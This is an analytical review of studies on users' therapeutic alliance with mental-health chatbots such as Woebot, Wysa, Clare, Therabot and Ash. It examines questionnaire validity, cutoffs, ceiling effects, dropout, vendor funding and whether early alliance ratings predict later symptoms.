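Even for human therapists, the evidence that alliance questionnaires measure alliance well is weaker than one might expect. *Persistence of measurement problems in psychological research* summarizes a review by Paap and colleagues of 66 studies of the Working Alliance Inventory, most of which lacked good evidence on its measurement properties, including its factor structure and whether its items cover the right content. The inventory's three parts (task, goal and bond) can also be hard to separate. *The Risk, Need, and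 Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* found that task and goal scores correlated at 0.86, and task and bond scores at 0.70, among 317 men in a treatment program for sexual offenses.

The mARM has had mixed results. In *German Version of the Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure*, von Wulffen, Marciniak and colleagues (2023) tested a translation on 144 students who had used a mental health app for three weeks. Alpha was 0.91 for the whole questionnaire but 0.42 for the items on the user's initiative, and by some of the usual criteria the answers did not fit the questionnaire's intended five-part structure. People who agreed with the statement "I am responsible for my recovery, not the app" tended to score lower on the rest, so the team removed it. None of the students reported a mental illness, so some may not have thought they had anything to recover from.

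Comparing chatbot users with therapy patients also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with equally strong alliances give the same ratings on average, whether they are rating a therapist or a chatbot. If a chatbot user gives "we set goals together" a low rating only because the phrase is an odd fit for software, her score will be lower than that of a therapy patient with an equally strong alliance.

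Luo and colleagues tested invariance across the unguided, text and video groups in their MyCompass trial. They checked whether the four items reflected a single factor in every group, whether each item was tied equally closely to that factor, and whether people with the same alliance gave the same ratings. The items passed, although the fit was better in the first week than in the last. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the tests could have missed moderate differences. The team had also chosen four items that earlier users and experts considered suitable for software. Luo and colleagues leave open whether ratings of a program are comparable to ratings of a therapist in person, and they would have to be comparable to support any claim that chatbots match therapists.

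### The 3.45 threshold

Darcy et al. and Beatty et al. both call a bond score of at least 3.45 high, a cutoff they attribute to *The working alliance in a randomized controlled trial* (Jasper et al., 2014). That trial compared group therapy with an internet program for chronic tinnitus (ringing in the ears). Its 64 participants rated their alliance with human therapists after two, five and nine weeks, which makes it an odd source for a standard applied to chatbots within five days.

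Papers also use the 3.45 bond cutoff inconsistently. Schäfer and colleagues apply it to the WAI-SR in general, although bond tends to score higher than the other parts. Woebot's average is above 3.45 for bond but not for the alliance as a whole. The abstract of Darcy and colleagues' paper gives 3.45 as the bond score of users with and without depression. In the body of the paper, however, 3.45 is the cutoff, and the users with the most severe symptoms average 3.78.

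Other researchers use different cutoffs. *Combined group and individual therapy for patients with avoidant personality disorder* treats 4 on a seven-point WAI-SR as satisfactory or better, because that answer is labeled "fairly often true." For the mARM, Schäfer and colleagues call 5 out of 7 a strong alliance and 4 a moderate one, though Xu describes 4 as the neutral answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the cutoffs of 4 and 5 become 3.0 and 3.67. The woman in the example, who scored 3.58, would meet two of the three standards but miss the mARM cutoff for a strong alliance.

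Kroenke and colleagues checked the PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 against clinical interviews. The chatbot studies report no comparable check for the 3.45 cutoff, so there is no particular reason to think that users just above it are better off than users just below it.

### Ceiling effects

Many users give the bond items the highest possible rating. In the CanRelax study, the median bond score was 4.25 out of 5, and at least a quarter of users scored 5. Because of this ceiling effect, if two people answer 5 to every item, their scores can't show that one feels a much stronger bond.

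Ceiling effects weaken the correlation between alliance scores and outcomes. Suppose five users would rate their bonds 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale with no upper limit, and their PHQ-9 scores fall by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, so the correlation between bond and improvement is 1. On a scale that stops at 5, their ratings become 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the correlation drops to 0.88.

Schläpfer and colleagues suggest this ceiling effect as one reason why bond predicted distress less well than task agreement did in their study, but it is probably a minor one. If the strength of users' bonds follows a bell curve and the top quarter of users hit the ceiling, a true correlation of 0.20 would show up as 0.19. If half of them did, it would show up as about 0.17. Despite the ceiling, bond scores in the CanRelax study also varied more than task scores (standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.75).

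### Keeping the old questionnaires or writing new ones

There are still good reasons to use the WAI-SR. It connects chatbot research to decades of work on human therapy, which a new scale would not, and people answer it consistently. Users' feelings about a chatbot are also real even if the chatbot has none. Some of the people Berry and colleagues interviewed found their app repetitive or generic, yet people missed it when it was no longer available, and one compared it to having a buddy. Beatty and colleagues found that 212 Wysa users had expressed gratitude to the chatbot unprompted, though some of that may be habit.

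The argument for new questionnaires is that the old ones omit much of what is distinctive about talking to software. Berry and colleagues' interviewees could be more honest with an app because they were less afraid of embarrassment. Xu's students valued a private conversation free of judgment, and they differed in whether they wanted to lead it or be led. The WAI-SR has no items on any of this. Xu also thinks standard scales may miss relationships that are still forming and shifting, and used diaries and interviews instead. Berry and colleagues concede that, because they based the mARM on a questionnaire about therapists, it too may omit things that matter only for apps, such as how robotic the responses seem.

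Some researchers now treat the digital therapeutic alliance as a concept of its own. Henson and colleagues use the term for the relationship between a patient and an app. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025) knew of no standard definition, so they reviewed 28 studies to propose one in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* Their framework keeps bond, tasks and goals and adds user engagement, along with whatever helps or hinders the treatment. Including engagement is risky because, if using a chatbot a lot counts as part of the alliance, use and alliance will be correlated by definition, and researchers can't test whether one leads to the other.

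Researchers don't have to choose between the WAI-SR and the mARM yet. Together they have only 37 items, so a study could give both to the same chatbot users, along with a satisfaction survey, and see which scores predict symptoms a month or two later. In 2018, Berry and colleagues called for a large trial to test the mARM against outcomes.

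## What it means that chatbots score as high as therapists

The claim that people bond with chatbots as strongly as with therapists goes back to two studies of mostly scripted programs. Darcy and colleagues put "human-level bonds" in the title of their 2021 paper on Woebot, and Beatty and colleagues made a similar comparison for Wysa in 2022. Users have since given generative chatbots similar ratings, so the high scores were not a chance result. But a high average rating doesn't show that the ratings predict who improves.

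### Woebot and Wysa

Woebot asked users for ratings in its chat window three to five days after they signed up. Of 177,212 eligible users, 36,070 (20%) completed both the WAI-SR and a two-question depression screen within five days of first using the app. A little over half of them screened positive for depression. Their average bond score was 3.84 out of 5, which Darcy and colleagues called comparable to published averages of 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT.

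The Woebot study did not statistically test the difference between its score and the one for individual therapy. The individual therapy score comes from only 88 outpatients, so its margin of error is about 0.16 points either way. The true gap between Woebot and individual therapy could therefore be anything from zero to about a third of a point.

In a bolder press release, Woebot Health (2021) said the bond "appeared to be noninferior" to the one between therapists and patients. To show noninferiority in medical research, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new treatment could be and still be acceptable, then test whether the gap is smaller than that. Nobody did this for Woebot. The company also said that the bond formed far faster than in the comparison studies and did not appear to fade. But those studies first had patients rate the bond after two weeks or more, so nobody knows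 how they would have rated it on day five. And Darcy and colleagues had only one set of ratings per user, which can't show whether a bond lasts.

Wysa invited 67,215 new users to take part in December 2021. The study included the 1,205 who agreed, reported symptoms of anxiety or depression, and completed the WAI-SR within five days of installing the app. None had bought anything in the app, so they were rating the free chatbot rather than Wysa's paid human coaches. Their total scores averaged 3.64 and their bond scores averaged 3.98.

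Three days later, 226 of them rated Wysa again, and the averages were 3.75 and 4.05. The abstract calls this an improvement over time but also reports that the difference was not significant. The people who came back may have liked Wysa more to begin with. Beatty and colleagues concluded that the alliance provides "critical support" for using digital mental health services, but their study did not track whether anyone's symptoms improved.

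### Newer chatbots

Clare's ratings come from a study with a much higher response rate. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, recruited 527 people through online ads. Participants talked to Clare by phone, and 348 of them rated it three to five days later, giving it an average total of 3.76. They needed only one introductory call of about three to six minutes to be included, so some may have rated how well they and Clare agreed on goals after that call alone.

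The Therabot trial offers much better evidence, because it had a control group and tracked symptoms. It recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot, with daily prompts, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. A brief from C4TBH, a research center at Dartmouth, gives the average alliance score as 3.59, similar to scores in outpatient psychotherapy. Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the chatbot, so they had far more experience to base their ratings on than most of Clare's users.

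National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that Therabot users' depression scores (PHQ-9) also fell, by 6.13 points compared with 2.63 in the waitlist group. Four weeks later, the gap had grown slightly, from 3.5 to 3.7 points. The reviewer notes that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were receiving other treatment, in some cases both medication and psychotherapy.

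Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as they could a mental health professional. But participants rated its similarity to a real therapist at an average of 4.90 out of 7, the lowest of the seven user ratings that C4TBH lists. The highest was ease of use, at 6.42.

Average ratings can also stay high beyond the first month. In *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, caregivers gave a generative chatbot called Pat an average of 4.10 at week 4 and 4.04 at week 12. But they were also attending live groups led by human therapists, which may partly explain the high ratings. The number of respondents also fell from 54 to 20, and most caregivers answered only once, so the steady average doesn't show that individual ratings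 held steady.

### How fair is the comparison?

The group-therapy benchmark in both the Woebot and Wysa papers comes from the tinnitus trial in *The Working Alliance in a Randomized Controlled Trial*. Both papers quote a bond score of 3.8, which matches what patients reported in week two. By week nine, the bond score had risen to 4.30.

| Partner | Raters | When | Bond | Task agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
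| Woebot | 36,070 | First 5 days | 3.84 | 2.99 | 3.36 |
| Wysa | 1,205 | First 5 days | 3.98 | 3.33 | 3.64 |
| Clare | 348 | Days 3–5 | 3.82 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| Group therapist | 26 | Week 2 | 3.83 | 3.27 | 3.62 |
| Group therapist | 26 | Week 9 | 4.30 | 3.98 | 4.20 |

The chatbots were rated in the first five days, so the fairer comparison is with the therapists' ratings from week two, and the chatbots do well against those. By week nine, the therapists were ahead of all three chatbots on every measure in the table, but the first-week ratings don't show whether the chatbots would have caught up.

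Comparing bond scores also makes Woebot look better. Its task agreement score was almost a full point below the therapists' score in week nine, and in research on online programs, task agreement predicted improvement better than bond did.

The tinnitus patients are an odd comparison for users of a depression app, since their trial excluded people with major psychiatric conditions. They also shared their therapist with a group, so each patient got about 11 minutes of the therapist's time per week. Beatty and colleagues list two more comparison groups, with average bond scores of 3.60 among 24 people in face-to-face therapy for depression and 4.10 among 73 people whose therapy combined sessions and online work. Because the human averages are so far apart, a wide range of chatbot scores could count as similar to a therapist's.

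Chatbot users are also self-selected. About 36% of the people in the Clare study said they wanted to avoid the embarrassment of discussing their problems with a human. Such people might rate software higher, and a therapist lower, than the average therapy patient would. Only 8 of the 527 had used another digital mental health tool, and Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty may have raised their ratings. A proper comparison would randomly assign similar people to a chatbot or a therapist and ask both groups the same questions at the same time. None of these studies did that, though the Therabot trial randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a waitlist.

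The average bond score also leaves out people who never gave a rating. Woebot asked its questions inside the app a few days after sign-up, so anyone who hated it and left on the first day would have missed them. For illustration, suppose the 80% who didn't answer would have given an average bond score of 3.0, which nothing in the study rules out. The average for everyone would then be 0.2 × 3.84 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.17, well below the 3.45 that Darcy and colleagues count as high.

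In the Wysa study, about 2% of the people invited were in the results, though some of the others were ineligible because they had too few symptoms. In the Clare study, 53 people were left at week four and 21 at week eight. Those who dropped out had been more distressed at the start, so the later ratings come from a smaller, less distressed group.

Therapy studies also lose participants. Of the 62 patients who started group therapy in the tinnitus trial, only 26 completed all three alliance questionnaires, partly because some skipped questions on the paper forms. The therapists' scores may therefore be inflated too, and no one knows whether theirs or the chatbots' are inflated more. The Therabot trial is least affected, since only 7 of its 210 participants dropped out.

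In human therapy, the therapist can also rate the alliance, so researchers can check the client's rating against it. Chatbot studies have only the user's rating. *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) combined 53 studies and found that clients rated the alliance 0.63 standard deviations higher than their therapists did. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.36. A patient may think therapy is going well while the therapist is worried about the lack of progress.

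Most of this research also comes from people with a stake in the results. Five Woebot Health employees wrote the Woebot paper, and the company will not share the data. Two of the Wysa paper's four authors worked for Wysa and designed the study. Clare's maker funded the Clare study and employed its first author, and Dartmouth developed Therabot and paid for its trial. These ties matter mainly for judgment calls, such as which therapy patients to use as a benchmark, whether to lead with bond or task agreement, and what to put in the press release. They are no reason to think that anyone made up the scores.

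### An average can't show who gets better

Even if a study fixed all these problems and found that chatbot users and therapy patients give the same average rating, that wouldn't show that the ratings predict improvement. If every user rated a chatbot 4, some could recover while others got worse, and nobody could tell from the ratings which users would recover.

The same is true when ratings differ. Here are two imaginary chatbots, each with five users who give the same set of ratings:

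| Alliance rating | Fall in PHQ-9 with chatbot A | Fall in PHQ-9 with chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5.0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Average: 4.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Both chatbots have an average alliance score of 4.0 and an average improvement of 3 points. But the correlation between alliance and improvement is 0.8 for chatbot A and −0.8 for chatbot B, so users who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more with A and less with B. Perhaps the users who like B most chat with it for company and skip the exercises. A company could truthfully advertise either product as having a "human-level" alliance.

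Like the Selfapy trial, the tinnitus trial found that alliance differed between treatments but results did not. By week nine, the group-therapy patients rated their alliance at 4.20, and the people in the online program rated theirs at 3.59. *Internet-based guided self-help versus group cognitive behavioral therapy* (Jasper, Weise and colleagues, 2014) still found no significant difference in how much the two treatments helped. Both worked better than an online discussion forum, and the benefits lasted for at least six months.

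Alliance may still have predicted improvement within each treatment. In week five, improvement had a correlation of 0.40 with task agreement in the online program and with bond in group therapy. These two results are shaky because the groups were small and the researchers calculated 24 such correlations, about one of which would be significant by chance. But they don't conflict with the finding that the two treatments worked equally well.

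Alliance ratings of human therapists can also be poor predictors of outcomes. A feature from the Society for Psychotherapy reports that, among 1,875 clients who completed five sessions, average alliance ratings correlated at only 0.05 with the change in distress between the first session and the fifth. Alliance scores varied little among these clients, which tends to weaken a correlation.

The first-week chatbot studies compared alliance only with symptoms at the start. Among Woebot users, bond and depression were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.04). Among Clare users, those with more anxiety and depression rated the alliance higher (a correlation of 0.37), as did lonelier users (0.25).

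This pattern could easily mislead researchers who follow such users over time. Suppose one user starts with a PHQ-9 score of 18 and rates the alliance 4.5, while another starts at 9 and rates it 3.5. Both then lose a third of their symptoms, ending at 12 and 6. The user with the stronger alliance did better by points lost (6 versus 3), worse by final score, and equally well by percentage improvement. Researchers therefore have to account for starting symptoms before they can conclude that alliance predicts outcomes.

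The Therabot trial measured both alliance and symptom change, but its main results are also averages. A mean alliance score of 3.59 and a mean symptom reduction of 6.13 points could occur whether the correlation between alliance and symptom reduction was strong, zero, or negative.

### What the ratings do refute

Despite this skepticism, the ratings are strong evidence that software can evoke a bond, which many people assumed was impossible before these studies. Darcy and colleagues were responding to critics who thought that technology without human empathy would prevent a bond from forming and would therefore be less effective. The ratings are evidence against the claim about bonds, but not the claim about effectiveness.

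Despite the low response rate, at least roughly 12,000 people reported a strong bond with Woebot, a scripted program, within five days. That holds even if none of the 141,000 users who didn't answer felt any bond with it. A bond score is the average of four whole-number ratings, so the highest possible score below the 3.45 cutoff for a strong bond is 3.25. The number of people above the cutoff would be smallest if they all scored 5 and everyone else scored 3.25. Even then, about a third of respondents, or some 12,000 people, would have to be above the cutoff for the average to reach 3.84.

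People could also bond with the software without mistaking it for a person. One Wysa user told the chatbot that it went out of its way to help others even though it had no emotions. Many people clearly feel some connection to a chatbot, and feel it quickly, though one can doubt what they mean when they say it cares about them.

The second part of the critics' view is about effectiveness. If chatbots can evoke a bond, the lack of one is no longer a reason to expect them to fail, but this doesn't show that they succeed. In a passage quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Michael Heinz and the rest of the Therabot team similarly write that companion chatbots can be highly engaging, but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical symptoms. The evidence that Therabot helps people comes from the comparison with the waitlist,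 and it would be just as strong if users had given the chatbot an alliance score of 2.

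## Whether alliance with a chatbot predicts later symptoms

People who rate their alliance with a chatbot highly in the first weeks seem to have slightly fewer symptoms later. The best estimate so far is a correlation of 0.18, close to the average of 0.21 for web programs. But that estimate comes from only 117 people and is barely distinguishable from no association.

The evidence is limited because most chatbot studies lack at least one part of a direct test, which requires measuring alliance early, measuring symptoms later, and adjusting for symptoms at the start.

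### Early alliance and later distress

Schläpfer and colleagues studied 117 people who used CanRelax, a relaxation app for people with cancer. All had been diagnosed with cancer within the past five years, and 79% were in treatment. The app offers seven relaxation and mindfulness exercises. Its scripted coach, Lumy, calls users by their nicknames, celebrates their achievements and adapts each weekly session to earlier ones. The researchers had contact with participants only when someone needed technical help.

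Participants rated the alliance after four weeks. After ten weeks they reported their distress on a scale that combines the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, without the question about suicidal thoughts, and is scored from 0 to 45. The average score fell from 16.2 at the start to 11.9. A randomized comparison with a waitlist had already shown that the app reduces distress, so the new question was whether people with a stronger alliance later had less distress than the others.

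Schläpfer and colleagues used a partial correlation to answer this question. In effect, they predicted each person's distress at week ten from their initial distress, age, sex, and how much they had expected the app to help. They predicted each person's alliance rating from the same four factors, then checked whether people whose alliance was higher than predicted also had less distress than predicted.

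Stronger alliance with the chatbot predicted less distress later, with a correlation of 0.18. (The paper reports it as −0.18 because higher outcome scores mean more distress.) The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.35, so the result is borderline significant. The interval also includes the correlations of 0.21 for web programs and 0.22 for early ratings of human therapists, so there is no reason here to think that alliance matters more or less with a scripted agent.

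Expectations that an app will help do not seem to explain the association. Someone with high expectations may rate the app highly and also report feeling better, so if expectations were the explanation, adjusting for them should have lowered the correlation. The correlation was 0.15 when the researchers adjusted only for distress at the start, and it rose slightly when they added expectations, age and sex.

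The association is small in practical terms. Squaring 0.18 gives 0.032, so alliance accounts for about 3% of the differences in distress that the other variables leave unexplained. Schläpfer and colleagues' estimate of about 5% is too high, since even their largest correlation for the whole group, 0.20 for task agreement, gives only 4%.

On the 45-point distress scale, a user whose alliance was one standard deviation above average would score at most about 1.2 points lower at week ten than a user with average alliance. This is 0.18 times 6.9, the standard deviation of week-ten distress scores. It is an upper limit because distress at the start already explains some of the spread in later scores. One standard deviation of alliance was 0.71 points on the five-point scale, so two users' alliance ratings would have to be about 2.5 points apart, say 2.0 and 4.5, before we would expect their distress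 to differ by 4.3 points, the average user's improvement.

The three parts of the alliance followed the pattern from web programs:

| Part of the alliance | Average rating (1–5) | Correlation with less distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task agreement | 2.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| Goal agreement | 3.46 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| Bond | 4.04 | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 |

Users gave their highest ratings to bond, the part of alliance with the weakest link to how they were doing six weeks later. With 117 people, the gap between 0.20 and 0.10 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had planned only the test of the total score as confirmatory. Larger studies of web programs found the same ranking, which makes the gap more believable.

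Besides the ceiling effect, Schläpfer and colleagues suggest that a strong bond may result from early improvement rather than cause later improvement. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the weak correlation. People who improve early will usually still be doing better at week ten, so a bond that resulted from early improvement should predict outcomes fairly well.

The researchers also report that alliance was linked to distress among women (0.20) but hardly among men (0.06), and they speculate that men may relate to the app differently. But the study had only 19 men, and their confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 0.54, so the result is compatible with a wide range of differences between the sexes, including none.

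### Improvement before the rating

The main weakness of the CanRelax result is that users rated the alliance at week four, when some could already have started feeling better. Suppose two users both begin with a distress score of 16. By week four, one has dropped to 10, gives the app some of the credit and rates the alliance 4.5. The other is still at 16 and rates it 3.0. Even if neither user's distress changes after that, the alliance ratings will appear to predict who is doing well at week ten, because they reflect improvement that had already happened.

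The CanRelax analysis adjusts for distress at the start but not at week four, so it can't rule out that early improvement explains the association. Schläpfer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to research on human therapy, where the association remains after accounting for early improvement. Whether that holds for chatbots is unknown.

Early improvement is an even bigger concern with the generative chatbot Ash. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. The current version of the paper includes data up to September 2026 and uses an adapted WAI-SR, a fuller measure than the single goal item mentioned earlier. Alliance in week two predicted depression and anxiety in week six, with correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33, both well above the CanRelax figure.

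They are probably not comparable with it, because they appear not to be adjusted for starting symptoms. Each extra point on the alliance total, which runs from 12 to 60, was associated with a PHQ-9 score 0.16 points lower. The standard deviation was 11.0 for alliance and 5.99 for the PHQ-9, so a simple correlation would have a size of 0.16 × 11.0 / 5.99 = 0.29. Its square is about 0.09, which matches the share of variance that the paper reports. If the calculation had included starting symptoms, which usually predict later ones well, the share would almost certainly be higher.

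Another result from Hull and colleagues makes starting symptoms a less likely explanation. They sorted users into three groups by how their symptoms and social lives changed over the year. All three groups had started with similar symptoms, but in week two the alliance averaged about 3.5 on the five-point scale among those who did not respond, 4.0 among those who improved and 4.4 among the few who improved rapidly.

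But most of the improvement in Ash users' symptoms came before the week-two rating. The average PHQ-9 score fell by 4.7 points over six weeks. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that scores fell about 2.8 points less in weeks three and four than in the first two weeks, and about 2.6 points less in weeks five and six. For the three periods to add up to 4.7, the drop in the first two weeks must have been roughly 3.4 points, more than 70% of the total.

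So the Ash correlations probably arise partly because people's opinion of Ash predicted their later improvement and partly because it reflected improvement they had already noticed. Three of the five researchers are current or former employees of Ash's maker, though an outside team using this design would have had the same problem separating the two explanations. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a second Ash study, still calls it an open question whether alliance works the same way with AI tools as in therapy.

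### Weekly ratings from two AI therapists

The best way to find out which comes first is to measure alliance and symptoms repeatedly, as Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues did with patients in face-to-face therapy. One chatbot trial has collected such data. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder to one of two AI therapists or a waitlist, with 34 people per group.

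Both AI therapists ran on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One used cognitive behavioral therapy, with exercises in questioning anxious thoughts and facing feared situations. The other used psychodynamic therapy, which helps people notice the feelings they avoid and the patterns they repeat with others. Participants didn't know which therapy they were getting. They could send up to 75 messages a day for four weeks. Every week they rated their social anxiety and filled in a six-item alliance questionnaire with a maximum score of 30.

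The average alliance score rose from about 22 in the first week to about 25 in the fourth, with little difference between the two therapies. Social anxiety fell in both therapy groups, but it also fell in the waitlist group, and at the end of treatment neither therapy group was significantly better off than the waitlist group. A month later, only the psychodynamic group was significantly better off than the waitlist group.

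The researchers did not test whether a good alliance in one week was followed by less anxiety in the next. They plotted the weekly scores but left statistical modeling of weekly anxiety for later. The trial was probably too small to detect such an effect anyway. In face-to-face therapy, the effect of alliance on the next session's symptoms was only 0.065 standard deviations. Detecting a correlation that small with reasonable certainty takes roughly 1,900 independent pairs of ratings. With four weekly ratings each, the trial's 68 users could provide at most 272, and ratings from the same user are not independent.

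Hlynsson and colleagues ran one analysis linking alliance to outcome. Among the 38 users with complete data, those who rated the alliance higher in week four tended to have less social anxiety at the end of treatment, after adjustment for initial anxiety, age, and whether the person had ADHD or autism. The effect size was 0.60, which converts to a correlation of about 0.29, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 0.5. The researchers calculated that the analysis could reliably detect only effects at least twice as large as the one they found.

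The methods section describes the week-four alliance rating as "early", but treatment lasted four weeks, so people gave the rating at about the same time as they reported their final symptoms. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether alliance predicts later symptoms. A rating from the first week would have been more useful, as would comparing the week-four rating with anxiety at the one-month follow-up.

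Some participants were frustrated when the generative chatbot forgot things they had told it or repeated exercises, which suggests that poor memory may damage the alliance. If poor memory also makes the therapy worse, alliance and outcome could be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

### Users who stopped

All these results describe people who kept answering questionnaires. The CanRelax analysis excluded 160 of 277 users because they provided too little follow-up data. Schläpfer and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the included and excluded users at the start of the study. They suspect that many of those who left had weaker alliances and benefited less, in which case the true association would be stronger than 0.18.

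That is a natural guess, but the follow-up of Clare users by Schäfer and colleagues points the other way. The longer people stayed in the study, the lower their first alliance rating had been:

| Clare users | People | Average alliance after 3–5 days |
|---|---|---|
| All active users | 348 | 3.76 |
| Still in the study at week 4 | 53 | 3.20 |
| Still in the study at week 8 | 21 | 2.91 |

The 295 people who had left by week four must have given Clare an average rating of about 3.86, since (348 × 3.76 − 53 × 3.20) / 295 = 3.86. That is about 0.66 points, or nearly one standard deviation, higher than the average rating from the people who stayed.

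Part of the reason may be that more distressed users gave higher ratings and were also more likely to leave. But the correlation between distress and alliance was only 0.37, so the difference in distress would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap. Perhaps some people gave generous ratings after one short call and then lost interest, while those who kept using Clare were more critical from the start. All four active users who had previously tried another digital mental health tool were still there at week eight, and they may have been harder to impress. Whatever the explanation, researchers can't assume that people who drop out of a chatbot study disliked the chatbot.

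Among the 53 people who remained at week four, alliance correlated only weakly with depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety, with no correlation stronger than 0.20 in either direction. Because people answered all the questions in the same survey, these correlations don't test whether alliance predicts later symptoms. They are also weak evidence against an association, because with 53 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with any true value from −0.07 to 0.45.

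In the same group, alliance was more clearly related to how many messages people sent. Those who sent more rated the alliance lower, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.36, while the number and length of phone calls had little relation to their ratings. In Bernaerts and colleagues' survey, by contrast, people with a stronger alliance used chatbots more often.

The Clare sample is too small and unusual to provide strong evidence. One table in the paper lists no participants from Germany at week four but three at week eight, although everyone in the week-eight group should also have been in the week-four group. The study had no control group, so the modest drop in distress among participants who stayed in the study could have happened without Clare.

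### The results side by side

The four analyses differ in timing and adjustment as well as in their results:

| Study | Chatbot | People analyzed | Alliance rated | Symptoms measured | Adjusted for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schläpfer and colleagues | CanRelax, rule-based | 117 | Week 4 | Week 10 | Starting distress, age, sex, expectations | 0.18 |
| Hull and colleagues | Ash, generative | Up to 217 | Week 2 | Week 6 | Apparently nothing | 0.30 (depression), 0.33 (anxiety) |
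| Hlynsson and colleagues | Two AI therapists, generative | 38 | Week 4 | End of week 4 | Starting anxiety, age, ADHD or autism | About 0.29, not significant |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Clare, generative | 53 | Week 4 | Week 4 | Nothing reported | No stronger than 0.20 in either direction |

The studies in the table don't show that alliance predicts outcomes better with generative chatbots than with rule-based ones. The higher correlations for generative chatbots come from analyses that adjusted for less or used ratings from the end of treatment, and both tend to raise correlations whatever the chatbot. Late ratings also raised correlations in face-to-face therapy.

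CanRelax is the only one of the four studies that both measured outcomes several weeks after the alliance rating and clearly adjusted for starting symptoms. Its 0.18 is therefore the best available estimate, even though it comes from a relaxation app with a scripted coach, used mostly by women with cancer. The Ash study is the closest evidence for people who talk to a generative chatbot about depression, but it probably overstates how well early alliance predicts later improvement.

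### Alliance ratings without an outcome test

Researchers could learn more from existing data. The clearest example is a study of 256 adults who used Woebot for eight weeks in 2022. Participants rated their alliance with the chatbot on day three, before much improvement was likely, and reported their depression and anxiety at the start and in week eight. This is almost exactly the design needed to test directly whether alliance predicts later symptoms.

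At least two papers came out of this study, and both addressed other questions. In *Demographic and clinical characteristics associated with anxiety and depressive symptom outcomes*, Chiauzzi, Williams and colleagues (2024) examined whether age, education, marital status and other characteristics were related to improvement, and left the day-three survey out of their analysis. *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention* did use the alliance ratings, but as 6 of 39 variables for sorting 202 users into three groups. The group that used the app least reported the strongest alliance and said they applied Woebot's suggestions most in daily life. Because the groups differ in use as well as alliance, comparing their symptoms can't show what alliance predicts by itself.

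A trial with teenagers measured alliance too late to test whether it predicts later symptoms. Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, randomly assigned 141 patients aged 13 to 17 to a version of Woebot or to online group therapy led by clinicians. After four weeks, the average alliance rating was 3.73 with Woebot and 3.63 with the clinicians, and depression had fallen by similar amounts in both groups. But the teenagers rated the alliance only once, at the end of treatment, and the follow-up a month later covered only safety. The main paper gives the average ratings but doesn't relate them to individual improvement.

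The Therabot team also has both alliance ratings and later symptom scores, but Schläpfer and colleagues note that the team had not explored the link between them. Beatty and colleagues have no later symptom scores to compare with their Wysa alliance ratings.

Other trials have alliance ratings that could help test whether alliance predicts later symptoms. In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, researchers testing a Polish chatbot called Fido adapted the WAI-SR but considered the task and goal items less relevant, because Fido's users choose their own tasks and goals. They therefore also looked separately at bond, the part least likely to predict improvement. *Mental Health Chatbot for Young Adults With Depressive Symptoms* describes a trial of the chatbot XiaoE that also measured working alliance. According to Im and Woo, XiaoE's users reported a significantly stronger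 alliance than a comparison group given an e-book, but this comparison of averages doesn't show whether users with a stronger alliance improved more.

Some researchers have instead studied what correlates with a strong alliance. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, people who felt emotionally safe with the chatbot, and felt heard and understood by it, rated the alliance higher. This is unsurprising, since the bond items measure something close to feeling understood.

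### How many people a study needs

A correlation of about 0.2 is hard to detect because small samples produce correlations of that size by chance. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the association is real.

To work out the number of people, statisticians first convert the correlation *r* to *z* using Fisher's formula, *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)). This hardly changes small correlations; for example, 0.21 becomes 0.213. They use *z* because its random error is easy to calculate. If many research teams each studied *n* people, their values of *z* would scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 / √(*n* − 3).

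A result counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. For 80% of studies to clear that bar, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard deviations further out, or 2.80 in total. So the number of people must satisfy

*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3.

For a correlation of 0.21, that is (2.80 / 0.213)² + 3, or about 176 people. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number needed:

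| True correlation | Example | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Average for web programs | 176 |
| 0.18 | CanRelax, total alliance | 240 |
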